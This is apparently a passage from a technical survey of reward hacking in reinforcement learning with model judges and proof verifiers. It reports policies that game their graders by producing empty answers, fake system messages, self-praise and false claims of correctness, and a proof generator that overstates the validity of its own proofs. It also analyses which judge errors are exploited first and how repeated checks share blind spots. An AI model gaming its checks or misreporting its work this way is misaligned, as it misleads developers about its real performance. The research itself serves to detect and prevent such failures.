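The bonus was the only intended difference from the control run, so CHERRL provides causal evidence that a consistent bias in a rubric judge is enough to cause reward hacking and reduce task performance. Exploitation also began earlier when the bonus was larger. When Wang and colleagues rewarded certain words on HealthBench, it began at step 133 with an $\alpha$ of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0.

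The experiment doesn't show that similar biases caused the failures Mahmoud and colleagues observed. Their graders mostly credited vague or partial answers, whereas CHERRL gives a large bonus for a simple feature unrelated to the criteria. The clean judge is also a language model, but two of the researchers checked its scores at 24 points in training and found an average difference of 0.095 from their own, which is small compared with the 0.5 bonus. All the main results come from a single 4-billion-parameter policy, and a stronger one might find the rare features too.

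Self-praise can also emerge without an injected bonus. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) counted it in policies trained with several rubric-based rewards. On a test with 541 prompts, one policy ended 133 answers with a summary or self-assessment, and 56 of those endings claimed that the answer had followed the instructions. The untrained model added 10 such endings, one of which made that claim. The additions often broke the instructions, and ignoring the first and last lines of each answer restored 12 points of the policy's accuracy. A policy trained with a different rubric-based reward ended only 17 answers this way, so the behavior depends on which rubric-based reward is used.

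## Which of a judge's errors a trained model finds first

A judge can have many errors, but a policy trained against it may exploit only one or two. In the CHERRL experiments, the policy left some injected biases unexploited, perhaps because it rarely produced the features those biases rewarded. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested whether this explanation can predict, before training starts, which of a real judge's existing errors a policy will exploit first.

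### Exposure

An error earns the policy a reward only if the policy writes the kind of answer that triggers it and the judge then accepts that answer. Suppose the policy writes $N$ answers per training step, a share $\hat{p}$ of them follow some pattern, and the judge accepts the pattern with probability FPR. The pattern's exposure is the number of rewards it can expect to earn per step at the start of training:

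$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

With 256 answers per step, a pattern that the policy produces 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. One that the policy produces 0.5% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about 1.2. The first pattern is rewarded more than twice as often, though someone who audited only the judge would worry more about the second.

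Before training, developers can estimate how often a judge accepts each pattern and how often the policy produces it. Lyu and colleagues measured acceptance by showing each judge every pattern on 471 problems. They measured how often each pattern appeared in 4,000 answers sampled from the policy, about 5% of what it writes in one training run.

### Thirty-six training runs

The policy, a small open model called Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was trained to solve mathematics problems with whole-number answers. One of seven judges compared each answer with a reference answer and supplied the only reward. A rule-based checker tracked whether answers were actually correct, without affecting training.

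The researchers looked for 14 kinds of answer with no real attempt at the problem, including stray symbols, random characters, unsupported claims to be correct, fake system messages and opening phrases with nothing after them. Only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 sampled answers fit any of these kinds, so no judge could have rewarded them often enough to matter.

Lyu and colleagues therefore taught the policy to produce the patterns by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they replaced with patterns. They made three starting policies, rotating the shares so that each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one policy, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. A judge accepted a given pattern at the same rate whichever policy it graded, so any change in which pattern was found first would have to come from how often the policy produced each one.

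Of the 36 main runs, 24 combined four judges with the three starting policies and two problem sets, one hard and one easy. Nine tested the other three judges on hard problems, and three were controls with no seeded patterns. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row.

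The policy exploited a pattern in 12 runs. The table shows how often each measure gave its highest score to the pattern the policy exploited first. The last column covers the 24 runs with the original four judges. It gives the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scored higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Measure taken before training | First exploited pattern ranked top | Exploited pattern scored higher |
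|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| Judge's false-positive rate on the pattern | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| How often the policy produced the pattern | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

The false-positive rate separated the patterns that the policy exploited from those it didn't nearly as well as exposure did, but it was much worse at predicting which one the policy would exploit first. In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had the highest product of false-positive rate and production rate, but not the highest value of either.

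Overall accuracy was a worse predictor of exploitation than guessing. Other researchers had made one judge, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, by fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to check answers. On the policy's ordinary answers, it was 97.9% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the base model (each figure averages accuracy on right answers and accuracy on wrong ones). But the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems and the base model in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the patterns on more than 60% of problems, while the base model accepted them on 13% and 37%. Ordinary answers hardly ever contain these patterns, so a test on ordinary answers could not reveal the difference.

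The 12 runs began from only three starting policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. Another six runs, each with its own starting policy, provide better evidence. Each policy had just two seeded patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. The researchers chose pairs in which one pattern was more common and the other more acceptable to the judge, and they recorded their predictions before training. The table shows one run from each of the three pairs.

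| Judge | Exploited first: produced, accepted | Exposure | Other pattern: produced, accepted | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 2.1%, 61% | 3.3 | 0.6%, 90% | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.5%, 69% | 4.3 | 0.7%, 86% | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1.4%, 90% | 3.2 | 1.9%, 30% | 1.4 |

The trained model found the pattern with the higher exposure first in all six runs. Predictions based only on the false-positive rate would have been wrong for the first two pairs, and predictions based only on the production rate would have been wrong for the third.

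Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, the starting step was about 280 divided by the exposure, or around step 90 for an exposure of 3.1. In the six later runs, exploitation began earlier, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

### Later takeovers and patched judges

Exposure describes the policy before training, so it does little to predict what happens after the model learns its first exploit. In three of the six runs with two patterns, the second pattern later replaced the first, and in all three the judge accepted the second more often. Once nearly every answer follows one pattern, another can spread only if the judge accepts it more often, so the judge's false-positive rate matters more late in training than at the start.

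Lyu and colleagues also repeated four runs after patching the judge to reject one pattern outright. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of them. In two of the four, the blocked pattern was the one the policy had exploited first in the original run. The policy then exploited a different pattern, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. Fixing a judge's errors one at a time may therefore achieve very little if other errors have nearly as much exposure.

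### Why exploitation appeared only on hard problems

All 12 cases of exploitation came from the 21 seeded runs on hard problems, and none came from the 12 runs on easy problems. Before fine-tuning, the policy had solved the hard problems in one or two of eight attempts and the easy ones in five to seven.

Part of the explanation lies in how group-normalised training turns rewards into updates. The policy writes several answers to the same problem, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

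$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of eight answers, each accepted answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt{7(1-q)/(8q)}$.

| Accepted answers out of eight | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
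|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 |

An empty answer gets an advantage of about 2.5 when it is the only one of the eight in its group that the judge accepts, compared with 0.54 when it is one of six accepted. In the actual runs, the judges that the policy could exploit accepted about a fifth of answers on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones. The advantage of an accepted exploit was therefore about 2.6 times as large on the hard problems.

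The cost of rejection matters too. A pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. Its average advantage is proportional to

$$\frac{\text{FPR} - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

For a pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time, this quantity is about 0.96 if the judge accepts 21% of all answers and −0.08 if it accepts 64%. On easy problems, the policy would do slightly better by trying to solve them than by using the pattern. Multiplying this quantity by how often the policy produces the pattern scored 0.993 at separating exploited patterns from the rest, compared with 0.974 for exposure, mainly because it correctly ranked the patterns on easy problems lower.

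The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause. If it is the main one, developers face a trade-off, because a policy has the most to learn from hard problems, but a single wrong acceptance also affects training most on those problems.

### How far the prediction carries

The evidence comes from a single 1.5-billion-parameter policy, trained for 300 steps on one type of problem. No exploitation occurred in the three control runs without seeded patterns, so the experiments show which pattern comes to dominate once a policy produces several of them, but not how often policies start producing them on their own. They sometimes do. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports earlier work in which policies trained against a judge that accepts answers with no content collapsed in five of ten runs,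 mostly into empty answers.

Newer judges aren't always better. Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, accepted one kind of pattern on 1.5% of problems, another on 0.4%, and no others. Lyu and colleagues did not train against it because no pattern could have had enough exposure. But Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released the same year, accepted one kind of pattern on 85% of problems and rejected nearly everything else, so a developer who tested it on only a few other patterns would have thought it safe.

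These patterns are also unusually crude. Rubric graders often credit vague or partial answers, which a policy writes without any seeding. Grading errors on such answers probably have high exposure from the start, but Lyu and colleagues didn't test them.

### Random and systematic errors

Researchers disagree about how much checker error training can tolerate, and the answer determines whether developers need to worry about any of this. The titles of two papers, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* and *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), seem to contradict each other. Gupta and Joshi argue that most such conflicts disappear once we consider what kind of error each study examined.

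*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is right. If a checker accepts 20% of wrong answers at random, nothing the policy writes can change that rate. A systematic error depends on some property of the problem or the answer, such as a format or a word, so the policy may learn to trigger it or avoid it.

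The evidence that imperfect checkers are good enough comes mostly from experiments with random errors. The expanded results of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, which use three to six runs for most error rates, again show small losses, of less than one point at error rates up to 20% and about two points at 30%. The true losses could be larger, since the 95% interval at a 20% error rate runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

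The mathematics explains why the policy could still learn. The noise reversed every verdict in a group of answers with probability $p$ and otherwise left the group alone. Reversing all the verdicts turns each advantage $A$ into $-A$, so the average is

$$(1 - p)A + p(-A) = (1 - 2p)A$$

At 20% noise, the average update still points in the right direction and has 60% of its original size. The researchers drew new noise each time a problem came up, so mistakes tended to cancel out. Reversing verdicts on individual answers instead, at a rate of 10%, lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, because this changes which answers in a group look better than others.

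*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* states that these experiments do not represent a checker with persistent blind spots. The paper also includes two runs with real model judges, which predicted whether programs would pass their tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy reached 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges recognised over 90% of correct results. Each judge had only one run, and the judges differed in several ways, but the run with the smaller judge looks much more like reward hacking than slower learning.

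Egashira and colleagues compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained small models on sums with decimals, where an exact checker could track true performance, and built specific errors into the checker used for training.

| Error in the training checker | Effect on true performance |
|---|---|
| Random errors | slower learning, usually to a similar final level |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | slower learning |
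| Rejects every right answer written in English | much slower learning |
| Accepts answers that are close to right | levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing a polite opening word | levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer naming a programming language | collapses |

Systematic rejections were surprisingly harmless because the trained model could avoid them. When the checker rejected all answers in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese. Systematic acceptances did lasting damage. Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 85.6% with a perfect checker, 64.3% with one that rewarded the polite word, and 0.6% with one that rewarded the programming language.

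The two words had different effects because of what the models wrote along with them. After the polite opening, the models still worked through the sum. To include the programming term, they wrote code for the calculation and made up its output, since they couldn't run it. Egashira and colleagues measure this by averaging the true advantage of all answers that contain a pattern. Rewarding a common pattern tends to cause collapse if the pattern usually accompanies wrong answers. If it usually accompanies right ones, performance tends to level off, because eventually every answer earns the reward and the policy has nothing left to learn from. Rare patterns that accompany wrong answers tend to disappear during training.

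A checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how much its errors would harm training. One checker accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one. Allowing errors only above or only below the right answer reduced the number of wrong answers it could accept but made the final result worse. The policy probably learned to aim consistently too high or too low.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* examined an error that is systematic but hard to exploit. The researchers replaced reference answers with wrong answers the model itself had produced. Gupta and Joshi report that average scores on five mathematics tests were 1.5 points lower when 10% of the references were wrong and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. Corrections that adjust the training update for the checker's error rates, like the one in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable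 yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, did not help here even when the researchers supplied the true rates.

Separating the two kinds of error resolves much of the dispute, but random noise can also do harm. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a Qwen model lost only about four points when 40% of questions had their rewards reversed, but a Llama model collapsed at 30%. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. In another study, training a Qwen mathematics model on random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Some of the apparent tolerance for noise may therefore come from what Qwen models had already learned.

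These results also limit what we can conclude from the theory in *Rate or Fate?*, where a positive Youden's J is enough for learning to succeed. The fine-tuned judge that the policy exploited in all three runs on hard problems had a J of about 0.96 on ordinary answers. It probably still accepted right answers more often than empty ones, so its J may have stayed positive. But the theory treats each problem separately, while a real policy uses the same weights for all of them. Giving an empty answer is probably much easier to learn than solving the problems, because it can earn a reward on any problem without the policy having to work out each right answer.

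### When acceptance rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse how a checker's systematic errors spread during training. They assume that the checker accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. If $p$ is the share of answers it accepts and $h$ is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, then $p(1-h)$ of all answers are right. Suppose acceptance rises from 40% to 50% while the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 25% to 50%. The reward has gone up by ten points, but the share of right answers has fallen from 30% to 25%. In general, correctness falls whenever

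$$p\,\dot{h} > (1-h)\,\dot{p}$$

where a dot means the rate of change. The left side is the correctness lost as errors make up more of the accepted answers, and the right side is the correctness gained from higher acceptance.

The share of accepted answers that are wrong can grow for two reasons. As these errors become more common, they contribute more to each update, which tends to make them more common still. An update that favours right answers over rejected ones can also raise the probability of accepted errors more than that of right answers, because both depend on the same weights.

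The researchers then prove that nobody can detect these errors from the training record alone. If a checker accepts 100 answers, its verdicts, the policy's updates and the record are the same whether all 100 are right or 30 are wrong. A monitor that uses only this record would therefore raise an alarm equally often in both cases. People can still recognise an empty answer as wrong, as Lyu and colleagues' detectors did, but they use knowledge that didn't come from the checker.

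To test this on a language model, Moya and colleagues had a 0.5-billion-parameter policy replace a series of digits according to rules. The checker checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint whose last two digits were right and whose other digits were wrong. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the policy's answers, but only 2.2% were right. The experiment made exploitation unusually easy, since the researchers had also trained the policy on examples of the error beforehand.

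They reversed the effect by auditing whether accepted answers were correct and changing the updates to make the errors they found less likely. The policy answered correctly 97.2% of the time when they audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. Egashira and colleagues also found that occasional use of an exact checker helped. Using it once every ten steps turned most early plateaus into delays, but preventing collapse required using it every second step.

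Both remedies relied on exact labels, which were easy to produce for digit replacement and sums. For a medical answer or a written proof, each audit would require an expert or another learned checker with errors of its own.

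## DeepSeekMath-V2: a trained proof verifier and a checker for the verifier

DeepSeek has tried using one learned checker to audit another. The final-answer checks it had used for R1-Zero don't work for most proofs, because the problem already states the conclusion and only the argument needs checking. Lean can check a proof only if it is written in formal code. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues described a system for proofs in ordinary language. They trained a verifier to grade whole proofs, a meta-verifier to check the verifier's stated reasons, and a generator to write proofs that earn high grades.

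### Training a verifier on expert scores

The researchers collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website that archives competition mathematics, and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Its first drafts were short and full of errors, so the researchers prompted it to revise them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap got 0.

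The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution. It writes an analysis of any faults it finds and ends with a score. If the expert's score is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the reward in training is

$$R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}}, \qquad R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the required parts and 0 if it doesn't. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the expert scored 0 receives half the reward.

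Shao and colleagues noticed that this formula leaves out the verifier's analysis. Suppose the task is to prove that the first $n$ odd numbers always add up to $n^2$, and the proof covers only $n = 1$, 2 and 3. An expert would score it 0, because three cases don't establish a general claim. A verifier that also scores it 0 earns the full reward, even if its analysis doesn't mention this gap and wrongly claims that 1 + 3 + 5 isn't 9.

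Other models also reject proofs for bad reasons. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 model configurations on proofs that experts had annotated. On average, the models rejected 57.5% of the invalid proofs, but only 45.2% for reasons that matched the experts'. About a fifth of their correct rejections therefore rested on wrong or incomplete reasons.

### The meta-verifier

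To close the gap, experts scored a set of the verifier's analyses. An analysis got 0 if every fault it alleged was unfounded and 0.5 if only some were. It got 1 if all the alleged faults were real, the wording was accurate and the score matched the faults. Shao and colleagues trained the meta-verifier to predict these scores, then added its verdict to the verifier's reward:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

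The factors multiply, so the verifier gets no credit for a correct score if its reason is wholly invented. The table shows the effect on the three-case proof, assuming the verifier follows the required format.

| Verifier's analysis | $R_{\text{score}}$ | $R_{\text{meta}}$ | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the missing general argument, scores 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names it and also invents a sum error, scores 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
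| Only invents a sum error, scores 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Finds no fault, scores 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

$R_{\text{meta}}$ is deliberately 1 in the last row, because the meta-verifier is instructed to treat an analysis that reports no faults as reasonable, even if the proof has obvious errors. The meta-verifier guards against falsely reported errors and leaves missed errors to the score reward. This works as long as the score the verifier has to match is correct.

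On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier measured this rise and had also supplied part of the training reward, so some of the rise may reflect analyses that suit the meta-verifier better without being more accurate. Shao and colleagues report no expert scores for the improved analyses. Better analyses are useful even when the scores are no more accurate, because the generator revises its proofs in response to them. For example, a generator that received the invented objection would try to repair a sum that was already right.

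Kong and colleagues also used a meta-verifier when they trained a 35-billion-parameter verifier using about 2,000 expert annotations. Their meta-verifier compared each analysis with an expert's, so it could penalise missed errors as well as invented ones. Here the meta-verification reward also modestly improved the verdicts. The trained verifier rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs with that reward, compared with 67.3% when the reward depended only on its verdict.

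*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies the same kind of reward to a verifier of images. The reward worked better when the verifier marked faults with boxes on the image instead of describing them in text, and when training used separate objectives instead of a combined one.

### Rewarding a proof and an accurate assessment of it

When Shao and colleagues asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore trained it to produce a proof $Y$ followed by a self-assessment $Z$ in the verifier's format, and rewarded both:

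$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (0.76\, R_Y + 0.24\, R_Z), \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}}(s', s) \cdot R_{\text{meta}}(Z)$$

Here $R_Y$ and $s$ are both the verifier's score for the proof, and $s'$ is the generator's own score for it. If the generator submits the three-case proof, scores it 0 and correctly explains why, its reward is 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 × 1 = 0.24. If it claims that the proof is complete, $R_{\text{score}}$ is 0 and so is the whole reward. The table gives the rewards for other combinations, assuming that any faults the generator reports are real when the verifier also finds the proof flawed.

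| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | From the proof | From the assessment | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |

The generator always gets a higher reward for writing a better proof than for accurately assessing a bad one. A nearly sound proof that it wrongly calls perfect gets twice the reward of a hopeless proof that it assesses accurately. The self-assessment matters most on problems that the generator can't solve. If the verifier gives every attempt at a problem a 0, the rewards differ only because of the self-assessments, so training reinforces the attempts that accurately report their flaws.

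Like Leng and colleagues' formula for stated confidence, this reward favours an extreme claim over partial confidence. If the generator estimates a 60% chance that its proof is perfect and a 40% chance that it is worthless, claiming a score of 1 earns 60% of the assessment reward on average, while claiming 0.5 earns at most 50%. The incentive to claim 1 is even stronger when the generator assigns some probability to a flaw but can't locate one, because an unfounded objection would lower $R_{\text{meta}}$.

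A larger weakness is that $s$ comes from the verifier. If the verifier misses a fatal error, the generator gets a reward of 0.76 for reporting it, as in the last row, and 1 for not reporting it. The formula rewards agreement with the verifier, which is the same as honesty only when the verifier is right.

It isn't clear how much the self-assessment term contributes. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra to write proofs. They largely followed DeepSeek's reward, but gave the proof a weight of 1 and the self-assessment a weight of 0. Their model still improved quickly, though they report no comparison with a model trained on both terms.

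### Labels without human annotators

As the generator improves, its errors become subtler, and the verifier needs new training examples to keep up. Experts take longer to label these proofs too. Shao and colleagues first helped them by generating several analyses of each proof to point out possible faults. They then noticed that confirming a fault someone else has pointed out, which is the meta-verifier's job, is easier than finding one from scratch. That let them automate the labelling:

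1. The verifier writes $n$ independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier makes $m$ assessments, and the analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. If at least $k$ valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis reports a fault that survives this check, the label is 1.
5. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to experts.

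Suppose each analysis has a 10% chance of finding a certain fatal flaw, the meta-verifier always judges correctly, and $k$ is 2. With eight analyses, there is a 43% chance that none finds the flaw and the proof gets a label of 1. There is a 38% chance that exactly one finds it and the proof gets no automatic label, and a 19% chance that at least two find it and the proof gets its correct label of 0. With 64 analyses, the chance of a correct label is 99%.

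In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human annotation entirely. Shao and colleagues say quality checks showed good agreement with expert judgement, but they don't give the agreement rate or the values of $n$, $m$ and $k$.

If the verifier never finds a flaw in a proof, the proof gets a label of 1 no matter how many analyses are run. The meta-verifier doesn't catch the error, because it only reviews alleged faults. Training then rewards the next verifier for approving that proof and the next generator for writing similar ones. Human labelers could have corrected such labels, but the last two rounds had no human labels. The published results don't show how often this happened.

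### Sixty-four checks and shared errors

For the hardest problems, DeepSeek used the verifier to decide when to stop searching for a proof. The system starts with 64 candidate proofs, and the verifier analyzes each one 64 times. The system selects the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its analyses, preferably ones that report faults. The generator then writes a revised proof for each pair, up to 512 per round. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds.

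If checks are independent, the chance of passing all of them is the chance of passing one, multiplied by itself once for each check. For eight checks,

$$\text{FPR}_8 = 0.60^8 = 0.017 \qquad \text{TPR}_8 = 0.95^8 = 0.66$$

A poor checker that accepts 60% of wrong proofs would accept only 1.7% of them if each proof had to pass eight checks. The share of right proofs accepted would also fall, from 95% to 66%. Repetition works here because wrong proofs fail each check much more often than right ones do.

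Eight checks may still be too few when the search produces hundreds of candidate proofs. If all 500 candidates for a very hard problem were wrong, about eight of them would pass. With 64 independent checks, almost none would pass, but only 4% of correct proofs would pass too. A single check would have to accept 98.9% of correct proofs for half of them to pass all 64.

Repeated checks by the same model aren't independent, though. They differ only in the randomness of the text it generates, so a mistake caused by a gap in the model's knowledge will appear in most or all of them. Suppose that 20% of wrong proofs contain an error the verifier never detects, and that the other 80% each have a 50% chance of passing any one check. A single check still accepts 60% of wrong proofs, but eight checks now accept 20.3% and 64 checks accept 20%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 proofs, of which 300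 are right.

| | Right proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Accepted proofs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 285 | 420 | 40% |
| Eight independent checks | 199 | 12 | 94% |
| Eight checks with a shared blind spot | 199 | 142 | 58% |

Correct proofs can also benefit when repeated checks give the same verdict. If the same 5% of correct proofs failed every time, the other 95% would pass any number of checks.

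Kong and colleagues' results suggest that the checks share many of their errors. Their final system accepts a proof only if it passes eight checks, and it rejected 85.0% of invalid proofs. If a single check rejects 72.1%, eight independent checks would let through about one invalid proof in 27,000. The system let through 15%, or roughly one in seven. Repetition was still useful, since it about halved the number of wrong acceptances.

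DeepSeek's search is especially prone to errors shared by the proof writer and the checker, because the final generator did both jobs. A model that misreads a problem while writing a proof may well misread it again while checking. Moshkov and colleagues used different versions of Nemotron as checkers and measured what each one added. They audited 300 proofs, counting a proof as correct if a jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 gave it full marks. In the table, "general" is the standard Nemotron model, "RL" is the one trained by reinforcement learning, and "SFT" is one fine-tuned on examples of proofs and verdicts.

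| Panel and number of passes required | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| General, 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| RL, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| SFT, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| RL and SFT, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| All three, 24 of 24 | 1.1% | 82.9% |
| RL and SFT, 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

The SFT version alone accepted eight wrong proofs. Adding eight checks by the RL version eliminated six of them, while adding eight by the general version eliminated only two. The gain therefore depends on whether the extra checks make different mistakes from the SFT version, as it did with Iyengar's panels of judges. The audit had an unusually large share of difficult, high-scoring proofs, so these rates wouldn't apply to an ordinary batch.

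Two of the 25 proofs that passed all 16 checks did not get full marks from the jury. One lost one point on a formality. The other scored 0 because it relied on a false symmetry and reached a conclusion that an explicit counterexample refuted. Both had also passed all eight checks by the general version, so no rule for combining those 24 verdicts would have rejected either proof.

Moshkov and colleagues tolerate the rejection of four fifths of correct proofs because, in a search, wrongly accepting a proof does more harm than wrongly rejecting one. A rejected proof stays in the pool, where the system can revise it or submit it if nothing better appears, but a wrong acceptance ends the search on that problem. Wrong rejections would do more harm in training than in a search, because the generator would learn to avoid sound arguments.

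### Results by grader

Shao and colleagues report some results that human experts graded and others that only their own verifier graded. The problems come from competitions including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO) and the Putnam, an undergraduate contest in North America. They also come from IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style problems from Google DeepMind.

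| Test | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025, 6 problems | experts | 5 solved, 83.3% of points |
| CMO 2024, 6 problems | experts | 4 solved and partial credit on another, 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, 12 problems | experts | 11 solved, 118 of 120 points |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | experts | ahead of DeepMind's Deep Think on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half |
| In-house set, 91 problems | own verifier | ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subject areas |
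| IMO 2024 shortlist, 31 problems | own verifier | scores rose with more rounds of revision |

The last two rows are much weaker evidence. The generator was trained to score well with earlier versions of the verifier that graded it, and GPT-5 and Gemini were not. Part of its lead could come from having learned what the verifier accepts. The claim that the generator can pick out its own best proofs has the same weakness, because the verifier decided which proofs were best on the shortlist problems.

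The expert grades are more persuasive, especially the score of 118 on the Putnam, where the best human score that year was 90. But the experts were DeepSeek's own, and none of the results came from official entries. On IMO-ProofBench, the experts followed the published guidelines, but the scores for competing systems came from the benchmark's creators, so small differences may reflect the graders. The competition problems had also been public for months when DeepSeek released the model.

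The expert grades also test the 64-check rule. Experts judged 20 problems from the three competitions fully solved, and Shao and colleagues report that these solutions passed all 64 checks. On the other problems, the generator typically identified real faults in its own proofs. Even if no flawed proof passed, a sample of 20 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14% among passing proofs, at the usual 95% confidence level.

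DeepSeek soon reused the method. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), published in December, describes a general reasoning model called Speciale whose training included the DeepSeekMath-V2 data and rewards. Speciale revised each proof until it gave the proof a perfect score or reached a limit. The company reports 35 of 42 points on IMO 2025 and 102 of 126 on CMO 2025, but its account of the evaluation doesn't name the graders.

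The best external test so far came when NVIDIA's system officially entered IMO 2026, which had new problems and official graders. It scored 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal. On four problems, the search found a proof that passed all 16 checks, and the graders gave all four proofs full marks. On the other two, the system submitted its highest-ranked proofs, which got one point each.

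NVIDIA's verifier had estimated a total of about 32 points, as did the jury of outside models that graded the proofs afterwards. Both overrated the two weak proofs, which Moshkov and colleagues attribute to a "shared blind spot" in model-based verification. Two proofs are a small sample, but models from four companies made the error, so using another developer's model as the second checker wouldn't have caught it. The verifier was right to withhold full approval from a later attempt at one of these problems, which the system produced after the contest. Independent mathematicians, working without the official marking scheme, gave that proof four points out of seven.

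## Model graders against mathematicians on written proofs

Six olympiad problems are too few to measure how often a proof verifier is wrong. That takes hundreds of proofs graded by mathematicians. Proofs suit this test better than most writing because experts who read the same proof usually agree on whether it is correct. AdvancedMathBench, from Kong and colleagues, includes VerifierBench, a set of 888 model-written proofs with an expert's account of the errors in each.

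### Fatal and recoverable errors

The problems come from undergraduate exams, doctoral qualifying exams, a Chinese student contest and textbooks. Experts with PhD-level training examined each proof in full, whereas most of the labelling for PRM800K stopped at the first mistake. The first mistake in a model's proof is often harmless, and a later one invalidates the argument.

The experts therefore separated fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones, which a small correction would fix. One proof was meant to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area. Step 5 contains a recoverable error, a mix-up of two sign conventions. Step 9 contains a fatal one. It goes from the fact that only the circle could be the shortest curve to the conclusion that it is, without a proof that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would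 prove that 1 is the largest whole number, because every larger number $n$ is smaller than $n^2$, so only 1 could be the largest.

This benchmark counts a proof as valid only if it has no errors of either kind. It therefore marks a judge wrong for accepting a sound proof with a notation slip, although many mathematicians would accept the proof too.

### How often acceptance means a valid proof

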